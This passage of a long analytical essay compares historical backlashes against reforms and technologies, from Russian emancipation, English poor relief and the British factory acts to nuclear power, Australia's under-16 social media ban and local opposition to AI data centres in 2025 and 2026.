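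The chronicle lists a cause for more than half of the disturbances. In the two years after the manifesto, 387 disturbances concerned liberation, and 350 of these were about its terms. Landowners drew up the charters, and many used them to cut the peasants' plots or keep the best soil. The government appointed arbitrators to check the charters, but it chose them from the nobility, and neighbours threatened those who sided with peasants. The novelist Leo Tolstoy, who served as an arbitrator, wrote that local nobles wanted to thrash him. By the start of 1863 about 73,000 charters were in force, and peasants had not signed about half of them. Some peasants concluded that the manifesto was a fake and waited for the tsar to issue the real one.

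From 1863, refusals among former serfs fell to about 21 percent below their rate before the reform, so a supporter of the relief-valve view could call the unrest a brief and painful adjustment. But the remaining disturbances were larger than before and more likely to bring out troops, and Finkel and colleagues think military force may have been the main reason for the decline. The study also cannot establish what would have happened if Alexander had kept serfdom, since a bigger revolt might have come later. Its evidence that the unrest was about the terms of the reform is strong, but the role of raised expectations is less certain because the chronicle does not record what peasants had hoped for.

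Other reforms have had similar results. Finkel and Gehlbach's *Reform and Rebellion in Weak States* describes how abolishing feudalism increased rural unrest in revolutionary France, and how ending private tax collection in the Ottoman Empire provoked disturbances among people who stood to benefit. These examples show that the pattern recurs, but not how often reforms calm people instead.

### Poor relief and food riots

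English poor relief had a better record. Under the Old Poor Law, from 1601 to 1834, each parish had to tax local property to support its destitute, who had a legal right to help. In the 1780s England spent about 7.5 times as much per person on relief as France. According to an essay in Books and Ideas, the Berkshire magistrates who met at Speenhamland in 1795 to supplement poor families' incomes also wanted to stop food riots from turning political.

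Piven and Cloward studied whether disorder expands relief, and Greif and Iyigun (2012) tested the reverse, whether relief reduces disorder, in *Social Institutions, Violence, and Innovations*. They compared local taxes for relief in 39 English counties at six dates between 1685 and 1815 with the number of food riots in the years after each date. Counties with more relief per person had fewer riots. An increase in relief of one standard deviation, a measure of how much counties differed, was associated with about 53 percent fewer riots than the average.

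This result was no longer statistically significant when the two economists allowed for nationwide changes over time. It returned only weakly when they left out relief in 1815 and the riots that followed. In that last period, counties with more relief had more riots. *What Did the Old Poor Law Really Accomplish?* (Greif and Iyigun, 2013) concludes that relief calmed people for over a century but then began to increase the population, and the calming effect faded. A simpler explanation for the last period is that poor counties both spent more on relief and had more reason to riot. The data for those years are a single comparison of 39 counties, which cannot separate the two explanations.

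Relief also did not reduce every kind of protest. Disputes over land and enclosure were more common where relief was higher. This makes sense if a concession mainly relieves the hardship it addresses. A weekly allowance helps a family buy bread but does not give back its grazing land.

Greif and Iyigun also suggest that calmer counties encouraged inventors, who had less reason to fear a mob. In the summary of their 2012 draft, they report that food riots reduced innovation, but the effect of riots on patents was not statistically significant in any of their six main tests. More relief was associated with more patents, and the association was statistically significant in three of the six tests. The patent records cover only a few years between 1797 and 1820, so this is weak evidence that relief protected new technology from its opponents.

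### The factory laws and the ten-hour day

The campaign for shorter hours in British textile mills is a closer comparison for a modern industry, because Parliament made several concessions to the same movement over two decades. In October 1830 Richard Oastler, a Yorkshire estate manager, published a letter in the *Leeds Mercury* comparing children's work in Bradford's mills to slavery. Workers across the textile districts formed Short Time Committees to demand a ten-hour day.

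Campaigners asked for a limit only on the working hours of children and youths, but grown men expected to benefit too, because mills needed children to join broken threads and would have to stop the machines when the children went home. The narrower demand also suited Parliament, where most members were willing to protect children but thought men should make their own bargains with employers.

The government understood the campaigners' plan. Its Factory Act of 1833 gave young children a shorter day than the campaigners had asked for, but owners could employ the children in relays and keep adults at work for twelve hours. The Act therefore reduced the harm that had shocked the public without giving the movement what it wanted. The law's most important innovation was its four paid inspectors, because owners had largely ignored an 1819 act limiting children's hours in cotton mills.

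| Act | Main limits in textile mills | What campaigners still wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 1833 | No children under 9 in most mills; 9 hours a day under 13; 12 hours under 18 | Shorter hours for everyone |
| 1844 | 6½ hours a day under 13, but work allowed from age 8; 12 hours for women; guards on dangerous machines | A ten-hour day |
| 1847 | 10 hours a day for women and under-18s from May 1848 | An end to relays, which owners used to evade the law |
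| 1850 | A fixed working day for women and under-18s, totalling 60 hours a week | The two hours a week that the 1850 Act took back |

Campaigners denounced the 1833 Act and kept campaigning. They learned how insecure it was in 1836, when the government introduced a bill to let mills work twelve-year-olds for twelve hours a day. The bill passed a Commons vote by a majority of two before ministers dropped it. Many of the campaigners were soon fighting the 1834 poor law, which was meant to make able-bodied people enter a workhouse to get help. From 1838 many of them joined Chartism, a mass movement for political rights.

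The Chartists wanted votes for all men, secret ballots and four other changes to Parliament. Many had supported the Reform Act of 1832 and felt betrayed when it gave votes to the middle class but not to them. Parliament refused to consider their petition of 1839, which had about 1.3 million signatures. That November soldiers killed more than 20 people during an armed rising at Newport in Wales. Parliament rejected a second petition, with more than 3 million signatures, in May 1842. A wave of strikes followed that summer, and workers stopped mills by pulling the plugs from their boilers. Wage cuts had started the strikes, but many strikers also demanded the Chartist reforms.

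The first Factory Act did not prevent any of this, and the second did not satisfy the Ten Hours movement. In 1844 the Commons voted for shorter hours, then reversed itself after the prime minister, Robert Peel, threatened to resign. The ten-hour law passed in 1847, when a slump had already left many mills working short hours and landowners were angry with manufacturers over the repeal of tariffs on imported grain. Macaulay, who had won his Leeds seat in 1832 by defeating the movement's parliamentary leader, had by then come to support it.

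Agitation died down after 1847 but revived when some owners began to employ women and youths in relays, as they had done with children. In 1850 a court ruled the practice legal. Parliament then fixed the hours between which women and youths could work, in return for a slightly longer week. Oastler thought this a betrayal, but the mass campaign faded within a few years. None of these laws covered grown men, but they usually went home when the women and youths did.

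The laws changed who worked in the mills. Children under 13 made up about 13 percent of cotton-mill workers in 1835 and about 5 percent in 1838. Some of that fall may not be real, since families and owners lied about ages and England did not register births nationally until 1837. The economist Clark Nardinelli argued in 1980 that child labour was already declining and that the law mainly sped up the decline. The share later rose again, after the 1844 Act let mills employ eight-year-olds for half the day.

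The British cotton industry kept growing as factory laws limited working hours. The economist Nassau Senior warned in 1837 that mills made their whole net profit in the last hour of the day, so a ten-hour law would ruin them. But British mills used about 290 million pounds of raw cotton in 1833, 590 million in 1850 and more than a billion in 1860. The laws may have slowed growth, but they did not cause the ruin Senior predicted.

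The historian Gareth Stedman Jones argued in 1983 that these concessions also helped to end Chartism. Chartists believed that a Parliament of property owners would never help working people, and this became harder to maintain once Parliament had restricted work in mines, made bread cheaper and shortened the factory day. It is a good argument, but other things changed at the same time. Trade improved after the late 1840s. The government met the last great Chartist demonstration in April 1848 with troops, police and tens of thousands of special constables, and arrested many of the leaders that year. Chartism faded without winning the vote, and the concessions, prosperity and repression probably all contributed.

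### Does anger build up like steam?

The relief-valve view and Tocqueville's reply both assume that disorder rises and falls with anger. They disagree only about whether a concession lowers anger or raises it. The sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought organisation mattered more than anger, tested the shared assumption.

In 1972 David Snyder and Tilly examined collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960. Their measures of hardship, food prices and the state of industry, did not predict the violence well. Measures of government repression and national political conflict did better, though not in every test. Tilly's explanation was that groups in the worst hardship often have neither the money nor the contacts to organise.

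The sociologist Seymour Spilerman tested whether riots in American cities in the 1960s were more common where black residents had lower incomes, worse housing or fewer jobs. Once he allowed for the size of a city's black population and whether it was in the South, none of these local conditions explained much. He thought this was because television had spread the same grievances to black communities throughout the country, not because grievances were unimportant.

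National averages can also hide hardship that falls on particular people. The price of bread in France is a poor measure of how a weaver fares when his trade is disappearing. The study of the Swing riots compared individual parishes and found more unrest where threshing machines had taken away winter work. In Russia there was some evidence for both explanations. Unrest over the terms of liberation was greater where fertile soil made the land worth fighting for. It also seems to have been greater where village communes had organised work on the lord's fields, although Finkel and colleagues found this clearly in only one of two tests.

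Hardship therefore explains who has a reason to protest better than it explains when they will. If so, anger does not have to build to a breaking point before people protest. They can resent an industry for decades without disorder, then act within months when an election, a split among the powerful or a new organisation gives them a chance. This weakens the case for making early concessions to stop anger from accumulating. It also means a concession can work in another way, because a law may change how people organise even if they stay just as angry.

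### Petitions, votes and police

The Reform Act of 1832 had this sort of effect. It gave some places more representation in Parliament and took it away from others, partly for reasons unconnected with how active their residents were. *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?* (Aidt and Leon-Ablan, 2025) counted petitions to Parliament from across England and Wales and found that petitioning rose in the places that gained representation and fell in those that lost it. Part of the rise came from more active civic groups. Having a local member of Parliament to present a town's petitions may also have helped.

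A petition is a lawful request, and people send one because they think Parliament might listen, so continued petitioning does not necessarily mean that the concession failed. The places that sent fewer petitions had lost the representatives who might have acted on them, so they were not necessarily more content. A fall in complaints can mean that people are satisfied or that they have given up.

The next major reform, the Reform Act of 1867, gives a better idea of how representation affects disorder. It roughly doubled the electorate in England and Wales by giving the vote to many urban working men. *Ballot or Bullet* (Rohner and Saia, 2020) used local and national newspapers to identify riots and other conflicts in 184 towns during 1868 and 1869. Before the Act, a man generally needed a home worth £10 a year in rent to vote in a town, so towns with many homes just below that level gained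 the most voters. The paper used this difference, after allowing for average rents and inequality, to separate the effect of the vote from other differences between towns.

In a town where the number of voters rose by the average of 89 percent, the chance of at least one conflict in a given month fell by about 9 percentage points, or 40 percent of its usual level. Rohner and Saia think the main reason was faster local economic growth. They estimate that the same increase in voters raised economic activity by almost 15 percent. That is a large rise for a period that ended only about a year after the first election under the new rules. The finding that conflict fell is more convincing than this explanation, and the main results do not establish how long the calm lasted.

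The 1832 Reform Act gave the vote mainly to people who were not rioting, and Chartism followed. In 1867, by contrast, many of the new voters belonged to the class that had been demanding the vote. They also had less need to protest in the streets, because candidates now wanted their support.

Concessions often come with more policing, which can make them look more effective than they are. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* (Cox, Fresh and Saiegh, 2023) argues that the 1832 Act made stronger policing possible. English property owners had long opposed professional police because they feared that the Crown would control them. This objection lost its force after the Whigs limited the Crown's influence over spending and elections. An 1835 law gave towns elected councils and required them to set up police forces. In 81 towns that did so in 1836, police accounted for an average of 23 percent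 of the next year's spending. Residents of a town that was quieter in 1840 than in 1830 may have been more satisfied or more afraid of arrest.

### When concessions calm people

A government's concession is most likely to reduce disorder if people wanted it, receive it as promised, and believe they will keep it.

Who carries out a concession matters as much as what the law says. Russia's government gave the job to landowners, who lost whatever the peasants gained. Britain used factory inspectors who did not own the mills, though they were too few and often had to bring cases before unsympathetic magistrates. A government that cannot control how local interests apply a reform would do better to promise less, because people will judge the result against the promise.

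People's belief in a concession depends partly on being able to check that it is kept. When mills used relays, an inspector had to work out when each woman or child had started. After 1850 anyone who saw women still at work in the evening could tell that the owner was breaking the law. Poor relief was even easier to check, because a family knew every week whether the parish had paid.

A concession that answers the wrong complaint can still be worth making. The 1833 Act did not satisfy the Ten Hours movement, but it spared thousands of children long hours. Ministers who expect such a law to calm public anger will be disappointed, however, and may then decide that the public is impossible to please.

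People who grant a concession to prevent disorder may mistake later lawful campaigning for that disorder. Textile workers began another campaign for shorter hours in the early 1870s, after many of the men among them had gained the vote. They used committees, deputations and pressure on parliamentary candidates, and in 1874 Parliament cut the working week for women and youths to 56½ hours. The earlier laws had not ended the workers' demands, but workers were now campaigning lawfully rather than pulling the plugs from boilers, as they had in 1842.

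## What separates regulation from abandonment and upheaval

Textile workers in Victorian Britain won shorter hours, Italian voters shut down their country's nuclear industry, and English judges sent some Luddites to the gallows. Opponents were angry in all three cases, so anger doesn't explain why the outcomes differed. Seven other factors are plausible explanations, and an observer could in principle check each of them before knowing how a conflict ends.

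### Seven candidate conditions

A trigger event with identifiable victims can turn a long-standing worry into a demand that politicians have to answer within weeks. The passengers who died on the *Moselle* could be identified, unlike the people coal smoke has killed. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* notes that opponents of a technology still cite its disasters decades later. This may be because the disasters changed the technology's course, or because citing them helps opponents whatever their real objection is.

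When a technical fix exists, legislators can require it instead of banning the technology. For example, they can require boilers to be tested and moving shafts in mills to be guarded. But if people object to a machine because it saves labour, any change that satisfies them also removes the owner's reason for buying the machine.

When a technology has close substitutes, banning it costs little, or at least appears to. In 1987 governments agreed to cut the use of CFCs, ozone-damaging chemicals found in refrigerators and spray cans. By then DuPont, a leading producer, could expect to make money from replacements.

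Open political institutions let opponents work through parties, courts and referendums. This should make regulation more likely, but could also lead to abandonment if a single vote or lawsuit can stop a technology.

The balance of winners and losers affects how many people will defend a technology. Few people may defend a large benefit if no one can make money from it. For example, replacing coal with nuclear power makes the air cleaner, but the power company cannot charge people for the cleaner air.

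People can accept a regulated technology if they trust inspectors to enforce the rules. Without that trust, they may prefer a ban, which is easier to check. Minnesota's farmers turned to sabotage after losing faith in the commissions that were supposed to hear them. Regulators have their own reason to be strict, since the public blames them for accidents but rarely thanks them for approving something useful.

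The usual argument against abandoning a technology is that rival countries would continue with it, so a country that stopped may lose the jobs and still face some of the danger. But rivals can also make abandonment easier, because a country can import what it no longer produces.

### Kitschelt's four countries

Researchers have paid most attention to political institutions. *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (Kitschelt, 1986) compared the anti-nuclear movements of France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. In the early years of the conflict, similar alliances of companies and officials supported nuclear power in all four countries, so Kitschelt looked to their political systems to explain why the movements fared differently.

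*Political Process Approach* (Honda, 1997) distinguishes between a country's "input" and "output" structures. Input structures are open if new demands can easily reach policymakers, which is more likely when there are many parties, the legislature is independent of the government, many interest groups compete for influence, and there are workable ways to build a coalition behind a new policy. Output structures are strong if the government can carry out its decisions, which is more likely when administration is centralised, the state has a lot of control over the economy, and the courts have little independence from the government.

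| Country | Input | Output | Expected tactics | Expected policy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Open | Strong | Working within the system | Much |
| United States | Open | Weak | Working within the system | Little |
| France | Closed | Strong | Confrontation | Little |
| West Germany | Closed | Weak | Confrontation | Little |

Kitschelt also expected movements with little access to demand changes to the political system itself, for example by founding green parties.

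The tactics broadly fit Kitschelt's scheme. He pointed out that the student movements of the late 1960s had also been more militant in France and West Germany than in Sweden and the United States. France kept building reactors, while Sweden and West Germany each retreated from a full commitment to nuclear power. Like France, both had weak national energy industries, so their retreat counted against a rival theory that governments protect nuclear power most firmly where that industry is weak. American and West German opponents made heavy use of the courts, but no appeals court in either country had permanently revoked a reactor's licence.

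Later events fit the scheme less well. Germany, where Kitschelt expected little policy change, has closed all its reactors. Sweden, where he expected a lot, voted in 1980 for an eventual phase-out but still runs six reactors. Kitschelt's defenders could reply that German opponents of nuclear power founded the Greens because the established parties had shut them out, and that the Greens then helped to write the phase-out law. But if exclusion can lead to twenty years of defeat and then to victory, the scheme needs a rule for when defeat turns into victory.

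It is also debatable whether West Germany was closed. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* describes how German opponents used the courts and the federal system to delay reactors. *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles* (1990), a comparison of the American, French and West German movements, calls the existing concept of political opportunity too simplistic. Honda adds that fixed institutions cannot explain why a movement grows, shrinks or changes tactics.

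### A test on eighteen countries

In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb extended the comparison to eighteen rich democracies, using events before the Chernobyl accident of 1986. For each country, Kolb calculated what share of its planned reactors the industry had cancelled or closed for reasons that were not purely technical or economic. A country that had planned 20 reactors and lost 8 for such reasons would score 40 percent.

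The protest movement's strength made no significant difference to this score. Divisions among political parties had the strongest association with it, and hostile public opinion was also associated with larger cuts. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a later comparative chapter, similarly argues that neither critical opinion nor large protests are enough to change policy.

Open institutions made no significant difference across all eighteen countries, but they did once Kolb left out Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, which had rather closed institutions but gave up nuclear power before building any plants. Kolb argues that a government that has spent little on a technology can drop it to avoid conflict. Once it has invested heavily, opponents can usually only obstruct construction, which requires courts, local governments or referendums.

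The four countries that never started were also small, with more hostile publics and more divided parties, so it is hard to say which of these differences mattered. Protest may also have helped divide the parties, in which case movements had more influence than the figures suggest. Even so, the study indicates that opponents need allies among the people who decide, and that preventing an industry is easier than closing one.

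### How much difference protest made

Kolb's figures show what successful cases had in common, but not how likely those successes would have been without protests. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) tried to estimate the effect of protests on several technologies by subtracting the chance of each outcome without protests from its chance with them.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
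|---|---|
| Britain's tighter climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a climate-engineering experiment | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt on modified crops | 30–50 |
| Germany's nuclear exit | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs in the late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons | 1–15 |

These figures do not show how much of the credit protesters deserve, because this also depends on how likely the outcome was without them. If p₀ is the chance without protests and p₁ the chance with them, the probability that an outcome which did happen needed the protests is

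(p₁ − p₀) / p₁,

assuming that protests never made the outcome less likely. Suppose protests raised the chance of Germany's exit by 20 points. If they raised it from 60 to 80 percent, there is a one-in-four probability that the exit needed them. If they raised it from 5 to 25 percent, the probability is four in five. Harrison does not give the starting points.

The estimates are also rough. Harrison spent two to four hours researching each case, though a separate study of modified crops went deeper. The article discloses that Harrison had taken part in several AI protests. The list covers cases where protest might have worked, so it cannot show how often protest fails. The estimates are one informed person's guesses, and their average is not a reliable way to predict whether another movement will succeed.

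Protesters arguably still deserve more credit for the halt on modified crops than for Germany's exit from nuclear power. No accident with a modified crop had frightened Europeans, so activists had to do much of the persuading. The Fukushima accident might have changed Angela Merkel's mind even without protests.

### Technologies that stopped early

Some technologies stall without a mass movement. AI Impacts drew lessons from nuclear power, climate engineering and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. One form of climate engineering, spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, might prevent $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year in damage from global warming for perhaps a thousandth of that amount. Yet researchers have done few outdoor experiments. In 2021 Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents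 an indigenous people, wrote an open letter against SCoPEx, Harvard's planned experiment. About a month later, the project's advisory committee put a test flight on hold, even though it would not have released any particles.

A small group could stop the experiment because the technology was still at an early stage and a few scientists controlled the research. Scientists can also undo this kind of restraint. After the editor of a major climate journal broke a taboo on discussing the subject, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within a couple of years.

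Restraint can then sustain itself. People oppose climate-engineering experiments partly because nobody has shown that the technology is safe, but researchers cannot show this without experiments. Nuclear power had a similar problem, since builders who complete few reactors have little chance to learn how to build them cheaply.

AI Impacts has doubts about its own lessons because it is unclear who could have profited from these technologies. Their abandonment may therefore not show that societies can resist a strong temptation. A company that expects to earn billions from a product will fight much harder for it than a university laboratory that wants to launch a balloon.

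### Twelve cases compared

The table applies the seven conditions to technologies from earlier sections. "Access" means that opponents could use votes, courts, referendums or powerful allies. "Wide concern" stands in for the balance of winners and losers, and means that people well beyond a single trade felt harmed or at risk. A technology has a substitute if most consumers could get much the same thing another way without noticing a large extra cost. The entries are judgements, and other people would disagree with some of them.

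| Case | Trigger event | Technical fix | Substitute | Access | Wide concern | Trust in enforcement | Rivals carry on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US steamboats | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Legal constraint |
| British textile mills, 1833–50 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Legal constraint |
| US railroads | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Legal constraint |
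| US meat packing | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Legal constraint |
| DNA research in Cambridge | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Legal constraint |
| Luddites' textile machines | No | No | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | Repression |
| Threshing machines | No | No | Yes | No | No | No rules | Yes | Repression, and a reform for others |
| Nuclear power, France | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Fading |
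| Nuclear power, US | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | Constraint that nearly ended new construction |
| Nuclear power, Germany | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Abandonment |
| Nuclear power, Italy | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Abandonment |
| Modified crops, Europe | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Near-abandonment of cultivation |

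Whether a technology is regulated or abandoned depends mostly on the available technical fixes and substitutes. In all five clear cases of legal constraint, a rule could reduce the harm people complained about, and consumers had no easy substitute. Travellers, for example, wanted safer boilers but still wanted to travel. Technologies were abandoned only where consumers hardly noticed the replacement, such as electricity from a coal plant or food from unmodified crops. Safety rules for reactors also could not satisfy people who feared a rare catastrophe, and labels on modified food could not satisfy people who objected to farmers growing modified crops.

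A country can keep a technology even when it has a substitute, as France did with nuclear power. It could have generated electricity from imported fuel, much as Italy did, and the Chernobyl accident alarmed people in both countries. The clearest difference is that Italians could force a referendum, while the French government had started its nuclear programme without even a parliamentary debate.

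A lack of political access or widespread concern helps explain why some movements won nothing for themselves. The Luddites and the Swing rioters had little of either, so we cannot tell from their defeats which mattered more. Minnesota's farmers could vote and sue but still lost, which suggests that access does little for a small group with few allies.

Trigger events affect the timing of an outcome more than its form. They preceded regulation in some cases, abandonment in others, and France's decision to carry on, while Cambridge and the railroads got rules without a disaster. A trigger doesn't have to involve the technology itself. Mad cow disease, for example, helped turn Europeans against genetically modified crops.

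The presence of rivals that would continue with the technology does not explain why some countries regulate it and others abandon it either. Germany replaced some of its nuclear power with imported electricity, and European farmers still feed their animals imported genetically modified soya. Ending production was easier for these countries because they could import what they no longer produced. Trust in enforcement may matter a great deal, but the nuclear cases provide too little evidence to tell.

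### Has a technology ever caused an upheaval?

The Swing riots come closest to an upheaval caused by a technology. Threshing machines helped to cause the riots, which in turn helped to bring about a reform of Parliament rather than of farming. But the machines were not the main cause of the upheaval, because the labourers had other grievances too and the Whigs had wanted to reform Parliament before the riots.

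Another candidate is the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev, its last leader, wrote in 2006 that the Chernobyl disaster was perhaps the real cause. Anger about nuclear technology did give people a reason to organise. Harrison describes a movement in Soviet Kazakhstan that forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear weapons tests planned for 1989. But the Soviet Union also had a failing economy and republics that wanted independence, and it had fought a costly war in Afghanistan. Gorbachev also had a personal reason to blame an accident more than his own reforms.

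Some technologies have helped people rebel against something other than the technology itself. Printing, for example, spread the ideas of the Protestant Reformation, which opposed teachings and practices of the Catholic Church.

None of these cases is an upheaval caused mainly by backlash against a technology. The weakest part of the relief-valve view is therefore its prediction that unrelieved pressure will burst the boiler and cause an upheaval, although concessions or repression may have prevented some. With no such upheaval among the cases, the table also cannot show what conditions would produce one.

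### What twelve cases cannot show

Seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways, and twelve cases can illustrate at most twelve of them. Some apparent patterns will therefore be accidents. Count Germany and Italy as one nuclear case, add modified crops, and compare these two with the five clear cases of legal constraint. If coin tosses decided whether a condition held, it would separate the two groups perfectly with a probability of

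2 × (1/2)⁷ = 1/64.

With seven such conditions, the chance that at least one would do so is about one in ten. The true risk of a false pattern is higher, because anyone who fills in the table already knows the outcomes. For example, it is easy to say that boilers had a technical fix now that the 1852 law has worked, but an observer in 1840, with a failed law and more deaths every year, might have written "partly".

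These cases are also famous, usually because something dramatic happened. Thousands of products have caused annoyance that later faded, and few historians write about them. Researchers can make this selection bias worse by returning to the same examples. Kolb found that almost every comparison of anti-nuclear movements included some or all of Kitschelt's four countries, while quieter conflicts in places like Belgium and Canada got little attention.

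How a country is classified also depends on the date. In late 2010 Germany would have counted as a case of legal constraint, because Merkel had just extended its reactors' lives. Italy now counts as a case of abandonment, but its government wants to bring nuclear power back.

### Age limits on social media

Australia's age limit for social media accounts, a recent case not in the table, offers a modest test. On 10 December 2025 Australia became the first country to require social media companies to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt had popularised the idea in a bestselling 2024 book, and parents who blamed social media for their children's deaths had campaigned for it. Companies face fines if they do not take reasonable steps to comply, but children and their parents face no penalty.

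Concern was widespread in Australia, and the elected parliament was eager to respond. Adults had no close substitute for the services they used every day, and age checks offered at least a partial fix. Based on the table, one would expect legal constraint rather than abandonment, and that is what happened. This was easy to predict, however, because few people had proposed closing social media to adults.

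Enforcement has gone badly so far. The internet regulator found that more than eight in ten teenagers were still using social media three months after the law took effect (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Study: Most Australian Teens Still on Social Media*, 2026). Most children aged 10 to 15 used it as often as before, while their parents knew less about what they were doing. The regulator blamed weak age checks. Its findings come from a two-year study of more than 4,000 people (The News International, *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban*, 2026). Another study put use among 12-to-15-year-olds at 85 percent six months into the ban (Stanciuc, *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice*, 2026).

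The government could point out that companies had removed more than 5 million accounts belonging to under-16s. Both sets of figures can be true. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so many of them must have had several accounts. A child who loses one can also open another or watch videos without logging in. The number of accounts removed shows how much work the companies did, but not how many children stopped using social media.

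The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, blamed the companies. *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (AdNews, 2026) reports that his government moved in June 2026 to double the maximum fine to A$99 million. The regulator would also gain the power to demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). Australia proposed these tougher penalties in under seven months, while Congress took fourteen years to replace its weak steamboat law. But the 1852 law that replaced it worked partly because inspectors could test a boiler directly, and a larger fine will achieve less if companies still cannot tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old.

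iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that ministers also defended the ban by comparing it to a minimum drinking age. The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a law has failed because some people break it. But a drinking age is easier to enforce because a shopkeeper can see the customer, and it would not be much of a success if more than eight in ten of the teenagers it covered ignored it.

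Other countries have followed Australia without waiting for better results. By July 2026 more than 20 had introduced or proposed restrictions, and five had them in force, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Growing list of countries move to ban social media for children*. ABC News' *The UK is banning children's social media use* (2026) reports that Britain announced plans in June to ban under-16s too. Rival jurisdictions did not undercut Australia because they had little to gain. A laboratory can move to another city, but a social media company cannot move its Australian users abroad, so the first country to restrict it risks few jobs.

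Not all these countries are copying the ban. Perrino (2026), in *The World’s Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals*, finds that governments generally prefer rules that make services safer by design. Such rules change how a service treats children, so they depend less on keeping every child out, although a company may still have to work out which users are children.

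## The backlash against AI in 2025 and 2026

Opponents of AI have many demands, unlike the Australian parents whose one clear demand was to get children off social media. AI's opponents object to the jobs it may replace, the fortunes people are making from it, the chance that nobody will be able to control it, and the electricity used by data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. In the United States, they have won far more against data centres than against the models themselves.

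### Opinion on AI and on data centres

Americans' general worry about AI rose after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and then levelled off. In surveys that *Artificial Debates* compiles, 37 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, 52 percent in 2023 and 50 percent in June 2025. Opinion on the pace of AI looks just as steady. In February 2026, 63 percent said it was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found 64 percent saying too quickly and 8 percent too slowly in October, though the pollsters may have worded the question differently. In a British survey of nearly 3,000 adults, 65 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 85 percent wanted stronger laws to make it safe.

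Opinion on data centres moved much faster. In September 2025, 44 percent of Americans said they would welcome one nearby (Fortune, 2025). In polls the next year, between 61 and 71 percent opposed one in their area. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October 2026 poll in Ohio in which 71 percent favoured a temporary ban on new ones. These questions also differed, and some of those who did not welcome a data centre in 2025 may have had no opinion.

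The most likely reason for the difference is that people have a way to oppose the construction of a data centre. A council usually has to approve it at a public meeting, where residents can object, but a company doesn't need a council's approval to train a model.

### How much construction opponents have stopped

Three organisations estimate the effect of local opposition on data centers, and each counts something different. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports Data Center Watch's figures for the next quarter. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts only investments that developers cancelled after sustained local opposition. Relae, a climate company, counts projects that community opposition stopped, and McLaren's *Data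 center cancellations double* (2026) summarises its results.

| Period in 2026 | Source | What it counts | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | About $130 billion |
| April–June | Data Center Watch, in TechSpot | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| January–September | Heatmap | Cancelled | Not given | At least $260 billion |
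| July–September only | Heatmap | Cancelled | Not given | About $130 billion |
| July–September | Relae, in McLaren | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

For the first half of the year, Data Center Watch's two quarterly figures add up to $198 billion and Heatmap's to about $130 billion. Data Center Watch is likely to report more because it includes delayed projects, which may still open. Adding the quarters together could also count a project twice if it stays stalled for six months.

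The third-quarter figures are harder to reconcile, because Heatmap's total is twice Relae's, even though both exclude projects that were only delayed. Heatmap surveys public officials, regulatory filings and local news, but believes it still misses some cancellations because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment. Of Relae's 16 projects, local governments formally denied seven, zoning bans ended four and developers withdrew five. Attributing a withdrawal to opposition requires a judgement about the developer's motive, because developers may also withdraw for lack of money or electricity.

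The trend also depends on the source. Data Center Watch's count fell between the first quarter and the second, while Heatmap found as much cancelled in the third quarter as in the previous two combined. Relae's count rose from seven projects in the third quarter of 2025, as *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) also reported. Data Center Watch and Heatmap both sell detailed versions of their data, which gives them a reason to present local opposition as a serious business risk. But even the lowest figure for a single quarter is $64 billion.

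Heatmap expects the largest American technology companies to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026. Dividing the $260 billion in failed projects by that figure gives about a third, which overstates how much of the boom opponents have stopped. The announced value of a project covers several years of spending, some projects would have failed anyway, and a developer that one county refuses can apply to another.

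### Bans, pauses and ballots

By August 2026, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause data center construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). Statewide limits came more slowly. That spring, Maine's legislature passed a bill to pause projects needing more than 20 megawatts of power while officials studied their effects (Governing, 2026, *A First-of-Its-Kind State Ban Targets Energy-Hungry Data Centers*), but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills ‘cover’* (O'Connor, 2026) later reported emails showing that a developer with plans for the town of Jay had asked local people for letters of support, to give Mills "cover" for the veto. The emails do not show whether the letters influenced her.

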